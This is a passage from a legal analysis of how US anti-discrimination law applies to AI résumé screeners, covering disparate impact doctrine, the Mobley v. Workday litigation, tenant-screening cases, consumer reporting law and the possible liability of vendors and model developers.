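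The two sides would argue about how to remove an employment gap, since filling it with work adds experience and closing it up changes the dates of other jobs. The expert also needs the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings. Federal rules require employers to keep application records for a year, and longer once someone files a charge. But the vendor usually holds the instructions, and the developer may have retired the model. A deployer that wants to defend its decisions has as much reason as a claimant to preserve all of this.

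### Job-relatedness and business necessity

Once the claimant has proved a disparity and its cause, the employer must persuade the court that the practice is justified. The Uniform Guidelines describe three kinds of evidence. *Criterion-related* validity means that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. *Content* validity means that the test samples important parts of the work, as a typing test does for a typist. *Construct* validity means that the test measures a characteristic, such as attention to detail, that matters for the job.

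A language model's score can look valid on all three counts without being valid. The vendor's instruction to compare each résumé with the job description doesn't establish content validity, because the model may not follow it. Roy and colleagues found a model that still shortlisted a software engineer after they removed three required qualifications from the résumé. A model's written explanation of a score is weak evidence, because it may not match how the model reached the score. For criterion-related validity, the chain would need performance data, which it has only for people it hired. Evidence about one version of the model may not apply to the next.

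The cut-off score needs its own justification. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), which concerned a running test for transit police, a federal appeals court held that a discriminatory cut-off must reflect the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. The grocery chain chose 70 because its recruiters had time to read about forty applications. That explains why it needed a cut-off, but it isn't evidence of whether a person who scores 64 can coordinate deliveries. Some courts apply a less strict standard.

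The Office of Legal Counsel would make this stage far easier for employers. It counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the Guidelines, depending on the kind of validity, and considers them unlawful. In its view, a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are job related, and would impose liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. Its examples don't include AI scores, but a deployer would surely argue that they should.

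Even on that reading, some screeners could fail. A tool that prefers whichever candidate comes second, or marks down two-column résumés, is arbitrary in the ordinary sense. If such a fault disproportionately excluded one group, the employer would struggle to name any business purpose it served.

### The less discriminatory alternative

If the chain justifies the screener, Whitlock can propose a replacement, such as the same tool with an instruction to ignore employment gaps, a different model, or a lower threshold followed by human review. An expert can reword a language model's instructions and rescore every applicant in an afternoon, whereas developing an alternative to a paper test could take months.

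She must also show that the alternative works equally well, and the lack of performance data weakens her case as much as it weakened the chain's. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that an alternative must match the original on cost and other burdens, and that a reasonable dispute about either should be resolved in the employer's favour. This is a serious obstacle if she proposes more interviews, but a much smaller one if she proposes deleting a sentence from the instructions.

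The chain might also argue that it could not have adopted the alternative because the vendor controls the tool. A court would then have to decide whether an alternative was available to the chain if it could have requested the change or switched vendors to get it. An employer that never asked for the change would have a weak argument that it was unavailable.

### Age and disability

Whitlock's most natural claim is under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under that statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the employer's defence is easier to establish. The employer must prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it can win even if a less harmful alternative existed.

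She may not be able to bring an impact claim at all. Two federal appeals courts, whose territories include Illinois and Florida, have held that the statute's impact provision protects employees but not outside applicants. If the chain rejected her in either territory, she would have to prove intentional age discrimination or rely on state law. Elsewhere, she may be able to bring the impact claim.

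Disability law could help her more. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids hiring criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled individual, unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. Because the wording refers to an individual, she would not need selection rates for a whole group. She would need to show that her back condition, or her record of it, counts as a disability, and that the gap lowered her score. Her score rises from 64 to 73 without the gap, which would be direct evidence that the gap lowered it enough to keep her below the threshold.

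### A model that reacts to a name

An employer can rarely justify disparate treatment, and a successful claimant can get compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII does not allow for disparate impact.

Paired tests are a good way to prove that a protected trait changed a decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual approach as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the chain's screener accepts a résumé under the name Emily and rejects the same résumé under the name Lakisha, the name changed the outcome. An expert would still need many pairs to show that race caused the difference, rather than the spelling or some other feature of the names.

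Intent is harder to prove because it is unclear whose intent would count. The developer may have tried to remove the bias, the vendor may not have noticed it, and the chain may never have heard of it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) argues that discriminating on the basis of a trait ordinarily requires awareness of it, because a decision made without considering the trait would have been the same if the trait had been different. That reasoning holds for a loan officer who does not know an applicant's race, but not for a lender whose model reacts to names, since the outcome can depend on race without anyone at the lender being aware of it.

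There is a good argument for holding the deployer liable anyway. If a recruiter secretly marked down Black applicants, the chain would be liable even if its managers knew nothing, and it should not escape liability by giving the same job to software. The counterargument is that a court attributes the recruiter's motive to the chain, and software has no motive to attribute. The law is unsettled, so a court that focuses on the words "because of" could find disparate treatment, while one that looks for a human purpose probably would not.

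A deployer's legal position gets worse once it knows that its tool discriminates. An employer that sees a paired test in which its screener gives different answers when only the name changes, and keeps using the tool, has in effect accepted unequal treatment. The Supreme Court has long held that knowing a neutral rule will harm a group does not amount to intending the harm, but a screener that treats names differently is not applying a neutral rule.

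The law is clearer on deliberate use of a proxy. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral-looking characteristic because it expects that characteristic to correlate with a protected trait. If the chain's manager added a penalty for employment gaps to avoid older workers, the penalty's neutral wording would not protect the chain.

If courts require proof that a person intended to discriminate, some people will have no viable claim for either disparate treatment or disparate impact. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, about 510 candidates probably lost a callback from GPT-3.5 because of their race, yet the overall impact ratio was too close to 1 for a typical disparate impact claim. Real applicants in that position might have no federal remedy.

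### Correcting a disparity

Suppose the chain checks its own records and finds that women pass at 0.70 times the rate of men. It may not correct this by adding a few points to women's scores or lowering their threshold to 66. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

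Throwing out the results can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than the others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven's pass rates failed the four-fifths rule, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

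An employer has more freedom before anyone takes the test. The Court said in *Ricci* that Title VII allows an employer to consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. The chain could therefore compare several versions of the screener on old or invented résumés, choose one that works equally well but produces a smaller disparity, and apply it to all future applicants with the same threshold. No applicant would lose a result already earned, and no score would depend on the applicant's sex. This freedom is a strong practical reason to test before use, even though such tests miss a lot.

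The Office of Legal Counsel casts some doubt even on this. It argues that a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, yet it accepts that refusing an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative can be evidence of discrimination. An employer could then attract suspicion both for adopting the alternative and for refusing it. The safest course is to base the change on what the job requires. If the chain finds that gaps do not predict how well people coordinate deliveries, it can remove them as a factor for that reason and keep the evidence.

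Editing a model's internal representations, as Karvonen and Marks did, is harder to classify. The edit is closer to deleting names than to adding points, because it applies the same formula to every application and makes the model's answer depend less on race. Title VII does not specifically address such edits.

Employers have also lost some protection for voluntary corrections. On June 29, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

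### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability. Agencies have since changed the cases they bring, the guidance they publish and their regulations.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and parts of credit law. On August 7, 2026, it issued the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which ends all its disparate impact cases. The FTC also gave up a newer theory that discrimination can be an "unfair" business practice under its general statute. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't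 enforce disparate impact* reports that the FTC also stopped monitoring three earlier settlements with car dealers.

The EEOC's main change, withdrawing the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines (including the four-fifths rule), is still pending. Law360 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October 2026. According to National Law Review, the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. One of those agencies, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, already removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules on July 31, 2026.

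The EEOC has also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, October 8, 2026). In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports it has required since 1966. According to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, these cover companies with at least 100 employees and show how many people of each sex and race work in ten broad job categories. The reports contain no data on rejected applicants, so they could not have proved a case like Whitlock's, but they can help an investigator decide where to look.

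Two agencies have published rules removing disparate impact from binding regulations. The Justice Department's rule, published on December 10, 2025, applies to its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, and it applies to the main credit discrimination regulation. The housing department, HUD, has also rejected or stepped back from disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

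### The argument about racial balancing

The government's central argument is that disparate impact law pushes employers towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The FTC argues that almost any requirement affects some group more than another, and that defending one in court is expensive and uncertain. On this argument, employers can reliably protect themselves only by equalizing outcomes across groups, which means considering race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, which discarded the exam because it feared a lawsuit from one group, then lost a lawsuit brought by another.

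This argument has some force against the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 0.79 can prompt an investigation and 0.81 usually does not, so an employer that knows this has a reason to aim for 0.81. Software makes that easy, since a vendor can keep changing its tool until the ratio passes.

A disparity alone does not make a practice illegal under Title VII. However large the disparity, an employer wins if its test is job-related and there is no equally good alternative. The ban on adjusting scores also rules out the most direct way to balance results across groups. Burrows argues that the law protects qualified workers of all backgrounds, and the Office of Legal Counsel agrees that majority groups can bring disparate-impact claims too. The National Women’s Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* lists AI résumé reviews among the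 screens that keep qualified people out for reasons unrelated to the job.

Many disparities are also too small to support a lawsuit, so the claim that nearly everything has a disparate impact is less worrying than it sounds. In the pymetrics records, about nine in ten positions with enough data showed no adverse impact against Black applicants, so the vendor's clients did not face a likely claim from those applicants over every job they advertised. The vendor tried to limit disparities, and other tools may do worse.

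In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for Title VII, with disparate impact serving only as evidence of likely intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, however, the Court ruled against the company although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the circumstances were suspicious, since the company introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 without mentioning intent. A court would have to read intent into that text to adopt the government's view, though *Callais* makes it more likely that the Supreme Court would.

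### Private lawsuits

An agency can stop bringing cases and withdraw its guidance, but it cannot repeal a statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the June opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable under Title VII. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) reports that the opinion does not end private suits. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can sue even if the EEOC declines to act.

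The table shows where a private disparate impact claim stood in early December 2026.

| Decision and statute | Can a private person bring an impact claim? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | Yes | Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 |
| Employment, age (Age Discrimination in Employment Act) | Employees can; courts disagree about applicants | Supreme Court decision of 2005; later appeals court rulings |
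| Employment, disability (Americans with Disabilities Act) | Yes | The statute covers criteria that "screen out" disabled people |
| Housing and mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | Yes | Supreme Court decision of 2015 |
| Other credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Unsettled | Some lower courts accept such claims; the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Federally funded programmes (Title VI) | No | Supreme Court decision of 2001 |

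Housing claims are secure for now because they rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which HUD cannot overturn by changing its own rule. The Court limited these claims by requiring the claimant to identify the policy that caused the disparity and by allowing the landlord or lender to explain the valid interest the policy serves. A tenant who challenges a screening score would have much the same difficulty as Whitlock in isolating the practice.

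Disparate impact claims are most doubtful in credit. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the credit statute refers only to discriminating against applicants, whereas the employment and housing statutes also cover actions that "otherwise adversely affect" people or "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The argument is serious because the Supreme Court relied on phrases like these in 2015. In 2018 the same office advised informally that reading the credit statute to include disparate impact was reasonable, but courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation. Since 2024 they have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

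Even if a court disagreed, a lender could argue that the new rule shields it from liability for decisions it made after July 21, 2026. The credit statute protects creditors that act in good faith in conformity with a CFPB regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. Claimants also often lack data on race, because lenders generally may not ask about it outside mortgages. They often estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method that the FTC criticises as unreliable. The statute does entitle rejected borrowers to the specific reasons for a refusal, which gives them an advantage over job applicants.

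A person refused a mortgage can avoid much of this uncertainty by suing under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans but not credit cards or car loans.

The federal retreat removes more protection in public services, because only agencies could enforce the disparate impact rules under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue to enforce them. If a police department that receives Justice Department grants uses a tool with an unjustified racial disparity, the Justice Department's disparate impact rule no longer applies, and a private claimant under Title VI must prove intentional discrimination.

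Private claimants have always brought most employment discrimination cases. The EEOC receives tens of thousands of charges a year but filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 30, 2026 (Littler, 2026). But a disparate impact case over a language model requires statistical experts and access to the vendor's system, while the claimant can usually recover only lost pay and legal costs. A single rejected applicant is unlikely to find a lawyer for such a case, so most will probably have to be class actions.

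## When a tool vendor or a model developer can be liable under US law

A class action against the grocery chain would cover only the people the chain rejected. The vendor sells the same screener to other employers, so a suit against the vendor could cover applicants to all of them and might force a change in the tool. But US discrimination statutes regulate employers, employment agencies, landlords and creditors, and don't mention software companies. A claimant has to show that the vendor, or the company that trained its model, plays a role that one of the statutes covers. Claimants have made progress against vendors, above all in *Mobley v. Workday*, although no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Their arguments are much weaker against a developer that sells a general model to anyone who wants it.

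### Mobley's complaint

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday on February 21, 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected every time. One rejection, he says, arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

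Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint on January 19, 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that it did not support any of the theories that would make a software vendor liable for hiring discrimination. Mobley filed a new version a month later. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported him by opposing Workday's second motion to dismiss. The EEOC argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of its customers, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

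### A vendor as the employer's agent

On July 12, 2024, Lin let the main claims proceed. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. At this stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so she decided only that Workday could be liable if its software does what Mobley says.

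Workday argued at the hearing that the word "agent" makes employers responsible for their agents without making the agents themselves liable. Lin ruled that the argument came too late and was wrong in any case. She had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable under Workday's reading if the employer didn't know.

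She also refused to treat software differently from people. In a 1982 case, *Spirt*, a federal appeals court had held an outside administrator liable for running a retirement plan that paid men more than women. Under Workday's theory, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Lin limited which vendors count as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither is the company whose email service delivers the rejections. This limit does not exclude the vendor of Whitlock's screener, because although the chain supplied the job criteria and the threshold, the vendor's tool judged how well she met the criteria.

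Mobley lost on three other points. Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because an agency must "procure" employees, which means finding them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. His claims of intentional discrimination failed because he alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and awareness of a harmful effect is not enough. Lin also dismissed a claim under California law that Workday had aided discrimination by its customers, because Mobley did not say which employers had discriminated or how Workday knew.

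Disparate impact was therefore the main claim left, and Lin thought that more than 100 rejections, some of them in the middle of the night, made it plausible. Later figures show how much weight that number can bear. More than 356 million applications went through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of success, independently of the rest, the probability of 100 failures would be

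0.924¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent.

For someone with half the average chance, it would be about 2 per cent. With millions of people applying, thousands could have a record like Mobley's without any discrimination. A long run of rejections is a fair reason to let a claimant see the evidence, but it would prove little at trial. Lin used it only for the first purpose.

### From one applicant to thousands

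On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age discrimination claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.

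Workday argued that nobody could belong to such a group because it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that a person rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Workday also argued that its customers choose which features to turn on, and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin replied that the question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for the whole group.

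The only immediate effect of this ruling was that potential members would get a notice. In July 2025, Lin extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. More than 15,000 people have joined.

### Who can get the evidence

The claimants then had to find out how the software had affected them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that represents employers, describe a ruling of May 29, 2026 in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday could withhold the data from its bias tests as privileged, because its attorneys had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had told customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, but she held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

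Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. Workday's contracts let it release the records under a court order, but it had no right to obtain them on demand, so it did not legally control them. Some customers had answered the claimants' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to resolve this themselves.

A vendor can therefore advertise its bias tests and still keep the results from the people it screened. This is reasonable in one respect, since companies might test less if every bad result became evidence against them. But withholding the results is a serious problem when the vendor's tests may be the only ones that cover all its customers. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

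### California law and disability proxies

California gives claimants a second way to hold a vendor liable. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, the state's supreme court held that the Fair Employment and Housing Act can make a company directly liable as an employer's agent if the company has at least five employees and carries out activities that the statute regulates (Jenkins, 2023). The defendant carried out medical examinations for employers. Kristina Raines had been offered a job as a food service aide on condition that she pass one. When the questionnaire asked for the date of her last menstrual period, she declined to answer, the examination ended, and the employer withdrew the offer.

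The court had earlier refused to make individual supervisors liable, fearing that the risk of ruin would distort their everyday decisions. Jenkins explained that a company is different because it usually performs one narrow task for many clients over several years, so it can afford legal advice on whether its methods comply. It can also negotiate with the employer over who would pay for a lawsuit. Both points apply to a vendor of screening software.

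On June 22, 2026, Lin applied *Raines* to Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability. If the claimants are right, Workday is liable for its own conduct. She also let people outside California use the statute, because they alleged that Workday designs, maintains and operates its tools at its California headquarters. Whitlock could rely on the same reasoning wherever she lives if her vendor runs its screener from California.

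The June ruling also allowed the disability claim of Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, to proceed, according to HR Dive. Her complaint says that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Her lawyers added these details after Lin found an earlier version inadequate in March 2026, and the new version also mentions interruptions in employment (HR Dive, 2026). Hughes has not yet had to prove that Workday's tools respond to any of these signals. To test that, an expert would need access to the software to rerun it without the gaps, as with Whitlock's nine points.

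Lin struck out two additions she had not authorised: a claim based on Asian American race and a theory that Workday is liable because it uses the tools in its own hiring. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims for age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The federal appeals courts that cover Illinois and Florida have said applicants cannot. If the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, eventually agrees, the claims of the 15,000 people in the federal age collective would fail.

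### The motions of November 2026

On September 14, 2026, the claimants asked to represent nationwide classes. According to Columbus' BIN 1230, they say that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases, which Workday disputes. They also point out that Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, which could have revealed his race. That is plausible, but a model could use that information for or against him, and the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates linked to Morehouse or Howard.

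Workday answered on November 10 with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, which Workday says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The challenged features are Candidate Skills Match and two tools from HiredScore, one that rates applications and one that finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two companies built these features on different data and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

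The other filing asks Lin to break up the age collective. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the great majority of the people who joined. It also says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

This is a serious problem for the claimants. A disparate impact case needs selection rates by age, and in 2025 Lin had expected graduation years or work histories to substitute for age data. Without an analysis of those rates, thousands of claims about one system would rest on personal accounts of rejection. The claimants can fairly reply that Workday and its customers hold the missing records, but they would still need the evidence.

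Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the people who joined report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail even without a biased tool. Suppose a biased tool cut a person's chance of an offer from 8 to 6 per cent. Over 50 applications, that person would expect 47 failures instead of 46 and could not notice the difference.

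Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she refuses to certify the classes and breaks up the collective, the named claimants could continue alone, but few others could afford to sue on their own. If she lets the classes and the collective proceed, the claimants would still have to prove that the tools have a disparate impact and that Workday is in fact an agent. Workday denies the claims and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

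### Tenant screening

The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable because of a protected trait, and doesn't limit that duty to landlords. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move with her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE, a screening program from CoreLogic. The program found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania that met WinnResidential's criteria for disqualifying applicants, and WinnResidential turned him down. The charge was later withdrawn. The on-site manager could see only that there was a disqualifying record, but WinnResidential's management had access to the details. WinnResidential nevertheless told a state agency that it did not know the facts behind such findings, because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

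Arroyo argued that screening people for criminal records disproportionately excludes Hispanic applicants. CoreLogic won after a ten-day trial, and in February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld its win on this claim. The court's decision, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), rejected the trial judge's view that the Act does not cover companies like CoreLogic. The US government had argued in 2023 that a screening company can be liable even if it does not make the rental decision, according to Law360's *Tenant Screener Can Be Liable Under FHA, Feds Tell 2nd Circ* (2023). But the court held that CoreLogic had not caused the denial. The landlord had chosen which offences counted, how serious they had to be and how far back to look, and it could still accept an applicant with a record.

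*Louis v. SafeRent*, a Massachusetts case against the same company under a new name, went better for the tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment, and SafeRent recommended declining her. She and others alleged that its score gave too much weight to credit history and no weight to the voucher, which would have paid much of the rent. In July 2023 a federal judge let the main housing claims proceed. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to limit its scoring of voucher holders for five years. The judge approved the settlement in November 2024.

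Two differences help reconcile the cases. First, CrimSAFE searched for records that matched the landlord's own list, while SafeRent's score, according to the complaint, depended on weights that the company chose and the landlord could not see. Second, the cases ended at different stages, so Arroyo had to prove causation at trial, while Louis only had to allege it. Whitlock's screener is more like SafeRent's score than CrimSAFE, because the vendor's instructions and the model produced the score of 64. But the grocery chain set the threshold at 70 and turned on automatic rejection, so the vendor would blame the chain, as CoreLogic blamed the landlord.

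### Consumer reporting law

A claimant can also sue a vendor under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) without proving any disparity between groups. The Act regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports for decisions on credit, jobs or housing. Such a company must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports accurate and must show people their files. An employer that uses a report must get the applicant's permission and provide a copy before rejecting them because of it. For a wilful violation, each person can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss.

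In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants argue that the vendor's scores are reports of this kind. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from outside their applications and rates their likely success from 0 to 5, without giving the notices that the law requires. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* lists *Kistler* as a related class action.

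That factual dispute matters because a vendor that only processes what an employer gives it has a good defence. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered software that the mortgage company Fannie Mae licensed to lenders to assess loans. The court held that the lenders, not Fannie Mae, used the tool to assemble and evaluate the information. A vendor whose screener processes only Whitlock's résumé seems to be in a similar position, although a vendor that runs the software itself and returns a judgement does more than license a tool.

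If the claim succeeded, Whitlock would learn that software had scored her and could correct a mistake. She would still need discrimination law if the screener had read her résumé accurately and marked her down for a fourteen-month gap.

### Claims against the company that trained the model

Workday, CoreLogic, SafeRent and Eightfold all sell products for judging people, but the developer of Whitlock's model sells a more general product. The vendor sends text to the model through an interface and gets text back, and the developer may not know that the exchange concerns a job.

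Agency is the most promising theory under employment law, but delegation is a weak point. The chain delegated the sorting of applicants to the vendor, which had the model do it. Whitlock could argue that the model performed exactly the function Lin described, and that a language model, unlike a spreadsheet, evaluates the candidate. Agency law also recognises subagents, whom an agent appoints to carry out part of a task. The developer would reply that it agreed to supply computing to a software company, that nobody asked it to screen applicants, and that the chain may not know which model the tool uses. The developer's argument is stronger for now, because Lin's test depends on what the employer delegated as well as on what the software does.

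California's statute could help the claimant a little more, because it covers anyone acting as an employer's agent "directly or indirectly", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. But the developer would still have to be acting as the employer's agent, and *Raines* concerned a company that dealt with the applicants itself.

Under California law, a vendor or developer can be liable for aiding and abetting discrimination even if it isn't the employer's agent. Under the test that Lin applied, the claimant must show that the employer discriminated, that the defendant knew the employer's conduct broke the law, and that the defendant gave substantial help. A developer that has read studies of bias in its model knows about a general tendency, not about a particular employer's conduct. Title VII has no aiding-and-abetting provision.

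In lending, a vendor's or developer's liability depends on whether it takes part in the credit decision. The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A vendor whose score determines the outcome of most applications might qualify as a creditor. The developer of a general model sets no loan terms and participates only in the loose sense that its product affects the result. The regulation also protects a participant from liability for another creditor's violation unless the participant knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before becoming involved.

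Consumer reporting law is an even weaker basis for holding a model developer liable. A developer that processes a résumé for a vendor isn't gathering files on people to supply reports, and *Zabriskie* weighs against liability for providing software that others use to evaluate someone.

Negligence and product liability law apply to companies of any kind, but Whitlock lost wages, and courts are generally reluctant to make a company pay strangers for purely financial losses. Product liability usually requires physical injury or damage to property. The most important ruling on a model supplier, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is therefore of limited use to her. It concerned a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot's maker, and against Google on the theory that it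 had supplied a component and helped to build it into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the theory.

Even if a court extended product liability to a lost job, a component's supplier would normally be liable only if the component was itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing it into a product that was defective as a result. Selling access to a model through an interface isn't substantial participation, so the claimant would have to show a defect in the general model, such as a consistent penalty for older candidates across ordinary hiring prompts. Evidence such as Bone and colleagues' finding that ten models all favoured younger candidates could support this, but the developer could answer that it never designed the model to choose employees.

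### Section 230

A developer or vendor might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996). Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post.

The defence would probably fail for a résumé score. The applicant supplied the résumé and the vendor supplied the instructions, but the model produced the score of 64, and the statute denies immunity to a company responsible even "in part" for creating the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to a website that made its users state their sex and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them, because the site had helped to develop the allegedly unlawful content. Whitlock also objects to a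 decision about her, not to the publication of the score, and would have the same objection if the score had never been displayed.

The best argument against liability is that the model is a neutral tool that rearranges other people's text. This argument is stronger for a job board that sorts profiles than for a screener that grades them.

### Developers that do more than sell a model

The outlook changes if the developer moves closer to the decision.

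| What the developer does | Claim that becomes stronger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sells its own screening product to employers | Agency | It performs the delegated function itself |
| Finds candidates and refers them to employers | Employment agency | It "procures" employees |
| Fine-tunes a model on a client's past hiring decisions | Agency; supply of a defective component | It knows the purpose and helps to set the criteria |
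| Learns that a customer's tool is unlawfully rejecting a group, and keeps supplying it | Aiding and abetting, in states that recognise it | It knows of the violation and helps it continue |
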